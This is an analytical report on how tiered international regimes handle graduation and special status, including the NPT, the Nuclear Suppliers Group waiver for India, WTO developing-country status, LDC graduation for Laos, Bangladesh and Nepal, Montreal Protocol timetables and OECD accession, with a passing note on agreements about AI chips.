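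Goodman (2026), by contrast, argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue caused the deadlock in 2015, 2022 and 2026. This describes the final obstacle well but may understate the underlying dissatisfaction. Elbahtimy recalls that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts, and reports that by the last day in 2026 many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the text passed. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), blames both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. The 2015 dispute also concerned the Middle East zone, which was part of the deal that made the treaty permanent.

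Slow disarmament therefore seems to be the main cause of the discontent, and permanence seems to have made it harder to remedy. The non-nuclear states already had a complaint in 1995. They then gave up the right to withhold renewal, which was their one collective means of penalizing the nuclear powers for ignoring that complaint. This remains a judgement, because it rests on a single treaty and only ten regular review conferences besides the one in 1995, and nobody can know how the nuclear powers would have behaved if a renewal decision had been due in 2020.

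### Why the exit had to lead downward

The treaty could not have resolved the non-nuclear states' grievance by letting some of them graduate, because any test for nuclear-weapon status would have defeated its purpose. Requiring a successful explosion would have rewarded the conduct the treaty exists to prevent. If states had qualified through good behaviour instead, the most trustworthy would have received permission to build bombs, giving their neighbours new reasons to want them.

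Moving the cutoff once would cause similar trouble. A new date of 1 January 1999 would admit India and Pakistan to the upper tier, since both tested weapons in 1998. Every later state with a bomb programme could then hope for another change, and states that had kept their promise for decades would have gained nothing by it. Promotion would also harm the states left in the lower tier, which joined largely to keep the number of nuclear states small.

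This differs from joining a club such as the OECD, where a new member does not normally endanger the countries still waiting. When the privilege itself is dangerous, the fair way to end the hierarchy is for the upper tier to give it up. South Africa showed that a single state can give up its weapons when it dismantled its small arsenal before joining the treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1991. The five nuclear-weapon states have agreed in principle to disarm, but they control the pace, and nothing happens automatically if they stop. Anyone proposing a similar agreement for AI chips would first have to decide whether wider access is dangerous in the same way or is a benefit that more states can safely share.

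### A seat under review and an exception without a test

A regime can bar states from rising out of one tier and still let other ranks change. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates some members of the next Board each year. It chooses the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced state in each region that those ten leave unrepresented. In practice the Board designates 13 members, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22.

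A state can gain or lose one of these seats without anyone acquiring a weapon, so regular review creates no comparable danger. Politics has still affected the choice of members despite the published test. In 1977 the Board gave South Africa's designated seat to Egypt because of apartheid, even though South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry. South Africa returned to the Board after apartheid ended. Most of the other designated members keep their seats year after year, which suggests that an annual review can become a formality unless someone has a strong reason to challenge the list.

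The Nuclear Suppliers Group's treatment of India shows what can happen when governments make an exception instead. The group, founded in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, coordinates the export rules of countries that sell nuclear materials and technology. Its rules normally required a customer without recognised nuclear-weapon status to place all its nuclear facilities under inspection. The 1995 principles had endorsed the same condition for new supplies, and the Acronym Institute read this as a way to put pressure on India, Pakistan and Israel.

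In September 2008 the group waived that condition for India, at the urging of the United States. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters could argue that this brought more reactors under inspection than continued isolation would have. But India gained the access to nuclear trade that other states had obtained by giving up nuclear weapons, even though it kept its own weapons and military facilities and never joined the NPT.

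The waiver did not change India's legal status under the NPT or create a path for other states. The group published India's commitments but no general criteria that another state could try to meet, and Pakistan failed to obtain similar treatment. The waiver had no end date and did not provide for automatic cancellation if India tested again. India, which had already promised to follow the group's rules, applied to join in 2016. China and several other members wanted criteria for all states outside the NPT before considering any one of them. The members could not agree, and India remained outside the group.

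## Do countries give up developing-country status in world trade?

Few governments have given up developing-country status in the World Trade Organization (WTO), although they may do so whenever they like. The status brings lighter duties, whereas the lower tier in the nuclear treaty has the heavier duties and cannot move up. Several governments have renounced some of the status's future benefits, but privileges have ended outright mainly where a formula or another government made the decision.

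### An expectation without a test

Trade officials call these lighter duties special and differential treatment. Some provisions give developing members more time to comply or excuse them from a rule, while others provide for help from richer members. Members declare for themselves whether they are developing countries, so more than three-quarters of them have access to this treatment, according to a British estimate quoted in the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026).

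The idea that countries should eventually outgrow developing-country status goes back to the Enabling Clause, a 1979 decision by members of the GATT, the WTO's predecessor. It let rich countries offer lower tariffs to poorer ones without extending them to everyone, as trade rules would otherwise require. In the same text, developing countries said they expected to make more concessions and "participate more fully" in the system as their economies grew. But the clause set no income level or date for this, and it did not say who would decide which countries had grown enough.

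A later attempt at review also had little effect. In 2013, members created a Monitoring Mechanism to examine how the special provisions work in practice. According to the United States, which wants to abolish the mechanism, no member has ever brought a provision to it. The mechanism reviews provisions, not countries, so it could not have ended any country's developing-country status. Still, its disuse suggests that a review needs someone who expects to gain from starting it.

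### India and the $1,000 test

The subsidies agreement does have an income test. A country loses its Annex VII exemption, as Egypt did, after three years with income of at least $1,000 per head. The threshold is in 1990 dollars, which makes the test more generous than it looks. By the WTO's figures, Indonesia's income per head in 2011 was $3,372 in current dollars but only $1,125 in 1990 dollars. India, at $1,521 in current dollars, was still on the Annex VII list.

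In 2017, the Secretariat's figures showed that India had exceeded $1,000 in 2013, 2014 and 2015, so its exemption was over. India kept its export schemes, and in March 2018 the United States challenged them in case DS541, valuing the subsidies at more than $7 billion a year. The schemes included duty-free imports for exporters and support for technology parks, according to Scroll.in's *India's export subsidies are illegal, rules WTO dispute panel, upholds US case*.

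The agreement also gave developing countries outside the annex eight years to phase out export subsidies. India argued that its eight years began when it graduated. The United States argued that the period had begun for every country when the WTO opened in 1995 and had ended in 2003. In October 2019 the panel sided with the United States, so a graduating country lost its exemption at once, with no time to phase out its subsidies.

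India appealed that November, but the WTO's Appellate Body soon had too few judges to hear the case, so the ruling never became binding. The governments settled the case in 2023 along with several others, after India had replaced its main scheme for goods exports. The formula had ended India's legal privilege without negotiation, but only a competitor with something to gain put pressure on the subsidies themselves.

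### Preferences that the giver can withdraw

Voluntary tariff preferences are easier to end because the government that grants them also writes the rules. The European Union drops a country from its general scheme once the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle or high income for three years in a row. China, Ecuador, the Maldives and Thailand lost their preferences this way at the start of 2015. The EU also withdraws preferences for particular products when a country comes to dominate the scheme's imports of them. A country can therefore graduate in one industry while keeping lower tariffs in another.

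Ecuador concluded talks on a free trade agreement with the EU in July 2014, months before its preferences were due to end, and the approaching loss may have encouraged it to do so. Such an agreement requires concessions from Ecuador as well as the EU, which is roughly what was expected of a growing economy under the Enabling Clause.

American law requires the president to remove countries from its trade preference programme when they reach high income, and allows earlier removal. The United States graduated Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in 1989, and Turkey in 2019. It also removed India in 2019, but because of a dispute over access to the Indian market. Congress let the whole programme lapse at the end of 2020. Beneficiaries can't block these decisions, so graduation is quick, but even countries that are still poor can lose their preferences.

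### Nine exits in 55 years

A country must agree to join the United Nations list of least developed countries (LDCs), as the UN's *Least Developed Countries Category* explains. Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe have declined, which suggests that a government's other concerns, possibly including the label, sometimes outweigh the benefits. The UN can remove a country without its approval, although it considers the country's concerns, according to Social Watch's *LDCs and Their "Graduation"*.

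With two qualifying reviews and a preparatory period, about six years separate the first pass from the exit even without delays. Most countries spent decades on the list before that. The WTO (2026) counts nine that have left since the UN created the category in 1971:

| Country | Joined the list | Left | Years on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 1971 | 1994 | 23 |
| Cabo Verde | 1977 | 2007 | 30 |
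| Maldives | 1971 | 2011 | 40 |
| Samoa | 1971 | 2014 | 43 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1982 | 2017 | 35 |
| Vanuatu | 1985 | 2020 | 35 |
| Bhutan | 1971 | 2023 | 52 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 1982 | 2024 | 42 |
| Laos | 1971 | 2026 | 55 |

The average is 39 years. Another 43 countries remain on the list, and 13 of them are on the path to graduation.

### One date, three countries

Laos, Bangladesh and Nepal were all due to leave the least developed country (LDC) category on 24 November 2026, but only Laos did. Its government had made graduation a national priority in 2000, according to Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026), and the country met all three criteria in 2021. Laos also had less to lose than Bangladesh because it sells much of its output to China, Thailand and Vietnam, and regional trade agreements give it access to those markets whether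 or not it is an LDC.

Bangladesh relies heavily on selling clothes to Europe. Its income per head was $2,921, above the $1,346 required for graduation, and its human assets index was 79.4, above the required 66, according to LightCastle Partners (2026), a consultancy. The government nevertheless asked to delay graduation by three years the day after it took office in February 2026. Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms* reported its argument that five years of shocks had hindered preparation. The government was also unsure of qualifying for GSP Plus, an EU scheme that cuts tariffs for vulnerable developing countries that implement treaties on rights, labour and the environment. It projected export losses of $17.5 billion a year, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

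The UN's expert committee concluded that a shorter extension would serve Bangladesh better, because a long one would delay the benefits of relying less on preferences, though officials in Dhaka announced that the committee had taken a "positive position" on the request. The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) also reports that the committee noted that all five earlier extensions for graduating countries had lasted three years.

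The General Assembly granted the full three years on 29 October by voice vote. No country opposed the request, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh's LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026), and the EU, France and Canada supported it while urging Bangladesh to continue its reforms. Bangladesh would have left the list if the Assembly had done nothing, but this default was easy to override because no government had much to gain by objecting. India's export subsidies, by contrast, faced determined opposition from the United States.

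Nepal's figures gave it a stronger case. It met the thresholds for human assets and vulnerability but had never met the one for income, which was $1,306 per head in 2024, when Nepal's was $1,300, according to UN DESA's *Country profile* (2025). It would have been the first country to graduate without reaching the income threshold. The government cited weak growth, regional conflict, slow preparation and pressure on remittances, according to Prasain's *Nepal reports its unreadiness to graduate from least developed country club* (2026).

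The government also warned that jobs in productive sectors could fall by 35%. The International Labour Organization expected a loss of about 132,000 jobs within five years. The International Trade Centre estimated in 2022 that tariff changes could reduce Nepal's exports by 4.3%, according to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status*. These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict, but a government that wants a delay has a reason to emphasise the most alarming one.

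Nepal first met the graduation criteria in 2015 and could have left the least developed country category in 2018, but it sought delays after an earthquake and then the pandemic. Rabi Shankar Sainju, a former Nepali trade secretary, told Prasain that the state had failed to use the extra time to strengthen private business or negotiate new trade arrangements. If Nepal leaves in 2029, it will do so 14 years after first qualifying.

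### Why promotion can be unwelcome

Graduation would hurt particular exporters from a known date, and garment manufacturers can organise to prevent those losses. The gains, such as a better reputation with investors and a shift to higher-value goods, are uncertain and would come later. A new government would take the blame for lost jobs, while its successor might get the credit for a stronger economy.

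Losing privileges suddenly makes matters worse, and since 2004 the UN and other bodies have tried to make the loss more gradual. In December of that year the General Assembly established the normal three-year preparatory period. The EU lets countries keep their LDC duty-free access for three years after they leave the list, so Bangladesh could keep it until about the end of 2032 if the EU doesn't change the rule. In 2023, WTO members encouraged other countries that grant preferences to phase them out gradually. The following year they gave graduates three years to adjust to WTO rules, during which they can still receive technical assistance reserved for LDCs. Laos will also be able to use a trade support programme for up to five more years.

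Only Botswana left the list in the 33 years before the 2004 decision, and eight countries have left in the 22 years since. Smoother transitions may have made graduation easier to accept, but many poor countries also grew faster after 2000. Countries still ask for delays despite the transition periods. Samoa got a delay after a tsunami and Vanuatu got one after a cyclone, both of which were hard to foresee. Bangladesh and Nepal already had five years to prepare, two more than usual because of the pandemic, and still asked for another three.

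### A deadline that moved to 2034

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, set a deadline rather than a test for its least developed members. They had until 1 January 2006 to apply most of its rules on patents, copyright and trademarks. But the agreement also required the members' TRIPS Council to grant an extension if these countries made a reasoned request. The council has extended the deadline three times, to July 2013, July 2021 and July 2034. The transition was originally ten years and is now due to last more than 38. A separate exemption for medicine patents, originally due to end in 2016, now runs until 2033.

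The wording helps explain why the deadline did not hold, since countries only had to request an extension and any refusal would have had to be justified. Most of these markets are also small, so drug and software companies in rich countries lose relatively little by waiting.

Richer members used the first renewal, in 2005, to obtain a promise from the least developed members not to weaken their existing intellectual property laws. By 2013, this had softened into a statement that they were determined to preserve their progress. The least developed members had asked for an exemption lasting as long as they remained LDCs, and in 2020 they asked for one lasting 12 years beyond graduation. Both times they received a new expiry date instead. Members have had to renegotiate because of these dates, but the exemption has not yet ended.

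A country loses the exemption when it leaves the LDC list, even if the group's deadline is later. This is one reason Bangladesh's pharmaceutical industry, which can make generic versions of drugs that are patented elsewhere, wanted to delay the country's graduation.

### Four automatic criteria

In 2019, the United States proposed a test for developing-country status in general. A member would give up special treatment in current and future negotiations if it met any one of four criteria:

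- It belonged to the OECD or had begun to join.
- It belonged to the G20 group of large economies.
- The World Bank classed it as high income.
- It accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods.

The American argument was more about bargaining than poverty. WTO agreements normally need consensus, and few countries will accept new limits on subsidies, for example, if the largest producers can claim an exemption. *On WTO Reform* (2025), from the Office of the US Trade Representative, adds that special treatment should help members become able to follow the common rules, and calls permanent exemptions untenable.

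China, India, South Africa and other developing countries replied in 2019 that self-declaration was a basic WTO practice, and that large economies could still have many poor people. The choice of measure matters a great deal. India, for example, met the G20 and trade-share criteria, but its income per head was a small fraction of that in rich countries. *Special and Differential Treatment Provisions in the WTO*, by Das, Mathur and Kumar, uses income per head to ask whether developing members have caught up enough to justify narrowing their special treatment. Income per head is the natural test if the purpose is to relieve poverty, but a country's share of trade matters more if the purpose is to make large traders accept common rules. The proposal let either kind of criterion disqualify a country.

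It also needed the consent of the countries that stood to lose. They refused it, so the WTO never adopted the criteria. But several governments made individual promises:

| Member | Promise | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2018 | Acted before the American proposal |
| Brazil | March 2019 | Gained American support for its OECD bid |
| Singapore | September 2019 | The US had threatened action against wealthier self-declared developing members |
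| South Korea | October 2019 | Faced the same threat, and kept its existing farm protection |
| Costa Rica | March 2020 | Close to joining the OECD |
| China | September 2025 | In a trade conflict with the US, and still calls itself developing |

These promises were narrower than graduation because they covered only negotiations, and the governments kept their benefits under existing agreements. The United States complains that Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Costa Rica kept their developing-country status, and that China attached conditions and excluded certain provisions. When China formally presented its decision in October 2025, American officials replied that China had "hardly anything left to lose" because WTO negotiations had broken down, according to *U.S. criticizes China's forgoing of developing country benefits* (Monicken, 2025).

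Shaw (2026), in testimony to the US Congress, credited American efforts with the decisions by Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. The timing supports this, and Brazil's bargain was explicit. But the same breakdown in negotiations meant that every country that made such a promise gave up little by doing so. These cases show that pressure and outside rewards can persuade a government to stop claiming new privileges, but they provide much less evidence that it will give up those it already has.

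### After the 2026 ministerial conference

When trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States blamed self-declaration for the WTO's dysfunction, and China warned that outside criteria would marginalise the most vulnerable members, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. A draft declaration would have left recommendations on special treatment to the next conference, as Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reported, but ministers did not adopt it. They also failed to agree to extend special treatment under WTO agreements for countries that leave the list of least developed countries, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. The least developed members had sought that decision for years, and it would have reduced what they lose by graduating.

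The American position had become somewhat more flexible by then. In its March paper, the United States said members need not adopt the four criteria of 2019, as long as they agreed on objective ones. Countries that met them could still negotiate any flexibility that was open to all members. Individual agreements could add their own criteria, for example where the main producers of a good are lower-middle-income countries.

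In July, a large majority of developing countries, including China, still opposed American and European plans to make special treatment time-bound and targeted, according to Kanth (2026), writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. In late November, WTO talks on special treatment dealt with two much smaller proposals, on customs valuation and balance-of-payments rules, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). Countries still declare their own developing-country status, and the next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

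WTO members have found it easier to agree on different treatment when they tied it to specific tasks. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013, which simplifies customs procedures, each developing country sorts the required reforms into three categories. It carries out the first at once, the second after a delay it chooses, and the third after a delay and with outside help. The dates it notifies are binding, although it can ask for more time. A country can therefore take on the full duties one reform at a time and still call itself developing.

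## Why did the ozone treaty's time limits for developing countries hold?

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, also gave developing countries lighter obligations. These countries took on the full obligations on the agreed dates, whereas special treatment in world trade has mostly outlasted its deadlines. By 2010 they had officially ended their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, apart from small exemptions, mainly for asthma inhalers.

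### A test and a ten-year delay

Article 5 limited a developing country's annual consumption of the first group of controlled chemicals to 0.3 kilograms per head, and the country could meet this limit either when it joined or at some point before 1999. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. A country of ten million people could therefore consume up to 3,000 weighted tonnes a year.

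A country whose consumption stayed within the limit of 0.3 kilograms per head received a ten-year delay and could apply for financial help. A country that exceeded the limit could lose both, but in 1992 the parties chose a gentler procedure. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/15*, they would consider each case at the country's request, and a committee could recommend a schedule of reductions and more aid. The limit also capped each country's baseline, the level from which the treaty measures its cuts. The baseline was the lower of average consumption in 1995–97 and 0.3 kilograms per head, so exceeding the limit in those years did not give a country a higher baseline.

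| CFC timetable | Developed countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97, up to 0.3 kg per head |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cuts | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 |
| Phase-out | January 1996 | January 2010 |

The phase-out dates are 14 years apart because developed countries brought theirs forward. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The treaty required a review of the developing countries' position by 1995, and that review could have postponed their deadline. After the review, the parties kept the deadline at 2010 by counting the developing countries' ten extra years from the 1990 timetable, according to UNEP.

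The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Developing countries are also close to their current limit for HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that first replaced CFCs. The Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) gives their latest reported consumption as 35.9% of the baseline and the limit from 2025 as 32.5%. By the time of the report, 197 of the 198 parties had reported their 2024 data.

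### What made the dates credible

In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of compliance for developing countries, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Richer and developing countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the Fund. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had objected to the lack of financial help in the original version. The donors renew the Fund every three years, and for 2024–2026 they agreed on almost $1 billion, the largest sum so far (Kantai, Nyingi and colleagues, 2023, *Summary of the 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*).

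Article 5 of the treaty ties developing countries' duties to this money, acknowledging that their compliance "will depend upon" financial cooperation and the transfer of technology. A country that cannot comply because the support is inadequate may notify the Secretariat, and the parties may not use the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to consider the case. Donors that withheld money would therefore have weakened their own case for enforcing the deadline.

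Countries also risked losing trade if they stayed outside the treaty. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* restricts trade with non-parties. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. The treaty now has universal membership, so the restrictions now matter mainly for parties that have not ratified newer amendments.

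The parties adopted a non-compliance procedure in 1992 for members that miss their targets. It starts with assistance, then moves to a formal caution, and ends with the suspension of treaty rights. When several countries exceeded their limits on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, the parties continued to help them but warned that their halon supply might be cut off.

The parties first used suspension in November 2025, when they halted trade in HCFCs with North Korea. North Korea had exceeded the limits in its own recovery plan in 2021 and 2023, and the treaty's limits in 2024. It replied that UN sanctions had deprived it of the assistance its plan depended on. The suspension probably had little practical effect, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. But it shows that the parties were willing to punish a developing country, though only after years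 of warnings.

Expert panels assess the science and the available technology at least every four years, and the parties can then adjust the timetables. An adjustment binds every party without ratification. If the parties can't reach consensus, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. Neither group can therefore impose a new date on the other, and the existing date stands if they disagree.

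In 2007 the parties used this power to bring the developing countries' HCFC phase-out forward from 2040 to 2030, and promised stable and sufficient funding in return.

### Moving in and out of Article 5

The parties used the consumption limit to decide some early cases. In 1993 they kept Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates out of Article 5 for using more than 0.3 kilograms per head, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/4*. They moved Malta and Bahrain in because new data showed they were below the limit. All six excluded countries later joined the Article 5 group.

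Rules adopted in 1994 limited what a country could gain from reclassification. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, a country that moved into Article 5 received only the remainder of the ten-year delay. A country without complete data could hold Article 5 status provisionally for two years, or up to four if it had sought help with the data. If it then lost the status, the Fund would finish paying for approved projects but would not approve new ones.

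The other half of the test, whether a country was developing, was vaguer because the parties had decided in 1992 not to define the term. They judged each application separately and accepted Georgia, Moldova, South Africa, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan between 1996 and 2004. For Moldova, they relied on other organisations' classifications, including the World Bank's, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/26*.

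Five countries have given up Article 5 status at their own request: Slovenia in 2000, Malta in 2004, Cyprus in 2005, Romania in 2007 and Croatia in 2013. All five had joined the European Union or were preparing to, and EU law required faster phase-outs anyway. Their departures are therefore weak evidence that countries will give up special treatment without an outside reward.

In 2023 the United States tried to have China reclassified as a developed country. No party had nominated another for reclassification before, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), which reports on environmental talks. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau replied that only the state concerned could ask to be reclassified, and Kuwait wanted the parties to consider more than economic growth. The meeting did not reclassify China.

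Governments have sometimes treated funding separately from deadlines. In *Montreal Protocol* (2023), an archived exchange of emails between EU governments, French officials wrote that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had informally agreed not to ask the Fund for money. Both countries kept the later deadlines. This reduces the cost to donors without requiring a country to give up its status, but the informal arrangement sets no test that could be applied to other countries.

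### Illegal production in China

The treaty has no inspectors and relies on governments to report their own production and trade. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 25% since 2012. Reported production was close to zero, so someone was probably making the chemical illegally.

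The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam companies that admitted using it. They used it largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

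The treaty's reporting system missed several years of this illegal production. Scientists detected it only because they were measuring the atmosphere independently, and they could locate the source only because there were monitoring stations downwind. Much of the world has no such stations, and in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new ones.

They have a similar problem with HFC-23, an industrial by-product that warms the climate 14,800 times as much over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Measured emissions exceed what governments report, and the gap led to some of the most heated discussions at a recent meeting, according to IISD.

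### Four groups at Kigali

At a 2016 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and HCFCs in cooling equipment. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment again gave developing countries later dates, but it split both developed and developing countries into two groups. The limits below are percentages of each country's baseline.

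| Group | Baseline years | First limit | Later limits | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 90% from 2019 | 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 2011–13 | 95% from 2020 | 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–22 | 100% from 2024 | 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 | 20% from 2045 |
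| Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia | 2024–26 | 100% from 2028 | 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042 | 15% from 2047 |

Ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, got more time because some substitutes work less well in high temperatures, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). They could get another two years, depending on a technology review before 2028. The parties could therefore address a specific technical objection without delaying the dates for every developing country.

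Most developing countries have met the 2024 freeze. Late in 2025, EIA (2025) found that 14 of the 122 countries with usable data were above their baselines. Several of these cases were reporting errors. Zambia, for example, had counted some refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately, and its corrected figures were within the limit.

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines exceeded its limit by 82%. It first proposed to return to compliance by 2035, which the parties rejected as too slow. Its revised plan has a 2027 deadline, and its consumption in 2025 was already within the limit.

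HFC consumption in developing countries as a whole began to fall in 2023, a year before the freeze. But the freeze was not very demanding. Each developing country's baseline includes 65% of its old HCFC baseline as well as its recent HFC use, so many of them can still increase their consumption. EIA complains that 82% of the national plans approved so far allow increases until at least 2029. The 10% cut due that year will be harder to meet.

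The 2029 cut will also fall in a period when the Fund has less money. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. That is at most 57% of the estimate, though the Secretariat calls it adequate. If countries miss the cut, they may be able to blame the donors under Article 5.

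### The climate convention's fixed list

The UN climate convention of 1992 also has two main tiers, but it has no consumption test or end date. Its Annex I lists the countries that were then OECD members, along with Russia and other former communist states in Europe. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits only for countries on this list.

The climate convention required a review of its Annex I list by the end of 1998, but nobody could add a country without its consent. According to the UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention*, the parties added a few European states in 1997, including Croatia, Liechtenstein and Monaco, after each had agreed. Most other countries had no reason to join, since Annex I meant more duties and no new benefits. South Korea and Mexico joined the OECD in the 1990s but stayed off the list. China, which became the world's largest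 emitter in the 2000s, also stayed off it.

The list became the subject of one of the main disputes in climate politics. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Developing countries answered that rich countries had caused most of the warming so far and should act first. A grace period like the ozone treaty's could have accommodated both positions, but governments never agreed on when one should end.

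The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the dispute by letting every country set its own target, much as WTO members declare their own status. Participation is wide, with 167 parties making new pledges according to a draft decision from the November 2026 climate summit, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The draft puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their plans, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C, but no party has a legal duty to close the gap.

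### Was ozone simply easier?

A common objection is that the ozone treaty had an easy problem to solve. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop. Substitutes were available for most uses, and developing countries consumed little at first, so a ten-year delay did limited harm. Fossil fuels power whole economies. Replacing CFCs also cost less than replacing fossil fuels, which made it easier for donors to pay. The Fund's record budget was about $330 million a year, while rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year in climate finance, roughly 300 times as much.

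This explains much of the difference between the two treaties, but substitutes were not always cheap or available. The Chinese foam makers broke the law because CFC-11 cost less, and HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year when governments agreed to limit it. The treaty also helped create the substitutes, because firm dates gave manufacturers a reason to invest in them.

The ozone treaty's design probably helped developing countries' deadlines hold, but mainly because the costs were low enough for donors to cover. The full duties began automatically, and the treaty's Multilateral Fund paid for much of the change. Low costs alone can't explain the result, because the WTO repeatedly extended the patent deadline for its poorest members even though their markets are small. Those countries could ask for more time and had no dedicated fund to pay for compliance.

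## How does earned entry work in the OECD and the European Union?

A country can join the OECD or the European Union (EU) only if every existing member agrees, and it has no set date for entry. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, developing countries took on their full duties on a known date, without a vote on each country. Candidates for the OECD and the EU rewrite large parts of their law to qualify, and the prospect of entry has changed some of them a good deal. But North Macedonia, which even changed its name, is still outside the EU 21 years after becoming a candidate.

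### From invitation to membership in the OECD

The OECD's Council, where every member has a seat, must agree unanimously before talks can start. Romania first asked to join in 2004, but the Council didn't open talks with it until January 2022, alongside five other countries. The OECD said it would draw up roadmaps only for countries that first confirmed their support for its values and priorities (OECD, 2022). Argentina confirmed its support only after a change of government, and its roadmap came in March 2024, nearly two years after the others.

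The roadmap names the committees that will examine the candidate. The candidate then writes an initial memorandum comparing its laws and policies with all the OECD's legal instruments, according to Business at OECD's *Accession to the OECD*. Romania must satisfy 25 committees and adopt more than 270 instruments, Romania Insider's *Romania closer to OECD accession after 18th approval* reported. The candidate pays for the process. It must also conclude an agreement on the organisation's legal privileges and immunities before the Council can invite it to join.

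Even a candidate with a favourable formal opinion from every committee may face extra political terms set by the members. An invited country signs an accession agreement and becomes a member once it has completed its domestic procedures. The four most recent members went through these steps at very different speeds:

| Country | Talks opened | Invitation | Membership | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
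| Latvia | May 2013 | May 2016 | July 2016 | 3 years 1 month |
| Lithuania | April 2015 | May 2018 | July 2018 | 3 years 3 months |
| Costa Rica | April 2015 | May 2020 | May 2021 | 6 years 1 month |
| Colombia | May 2013 | May 2018 | April 2020 | 6 years 11 months |

Latvia and Lithuania already belonged to the EU, so they had less law to change. Colombia's reviews were slower, partly because the United States used the trade review to press old complaints about trucks, medicines and copyright. Colombia then took almost two more years to ratify at home.

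The OECD put Russia's membership talks on hold in March 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and terminated them in February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Both decisions responded to Russia's conduct abroad, which the technical reviews did not cover.

### Eight candidates and one unfinished chapter

The OECD chose six countries for membership talks in January 2022 and later opened talks with Indonesia and Thailand. None of the original six had joined by May 2026.

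| Candidate | Roadmap | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | June 2022 | 24 of 25 chapters closed; trade outstanding in December 2026 |
| Bulgaria | June 2022 | Near the end of its reviews in mid-2026 |
| Croatia | June 2022 | Still waiting to join in October 2026 |
| Brazil and Peru | June 2022 | Talks under way in May 2026 |
| Argentina and Indonesia | March 2024 | Talks under way in May 2026 |
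| Thailand | July 2024 | Committee reviews began in December 2025 |

Romania is the furthest along. It had 18 favourable opinions in January 2026 and received the 24th of the 25 it needs on 2 April, according to Dumitrescu's *Romania receives 24th favorable opinion out of 25 needed to join OECD*. Eight months later it still lacked the last one. Prime Minister Luca Niculescu told the Council on 7 December that Romania had "practically" finished the technical work and hoped for consensus on trade, AGERPRES's *PM Niculescu* (2026) reported. In October he had called the remaining obstacle "one small detail". A candidate can therefore move quickly through the reviews and still not know when it will join.

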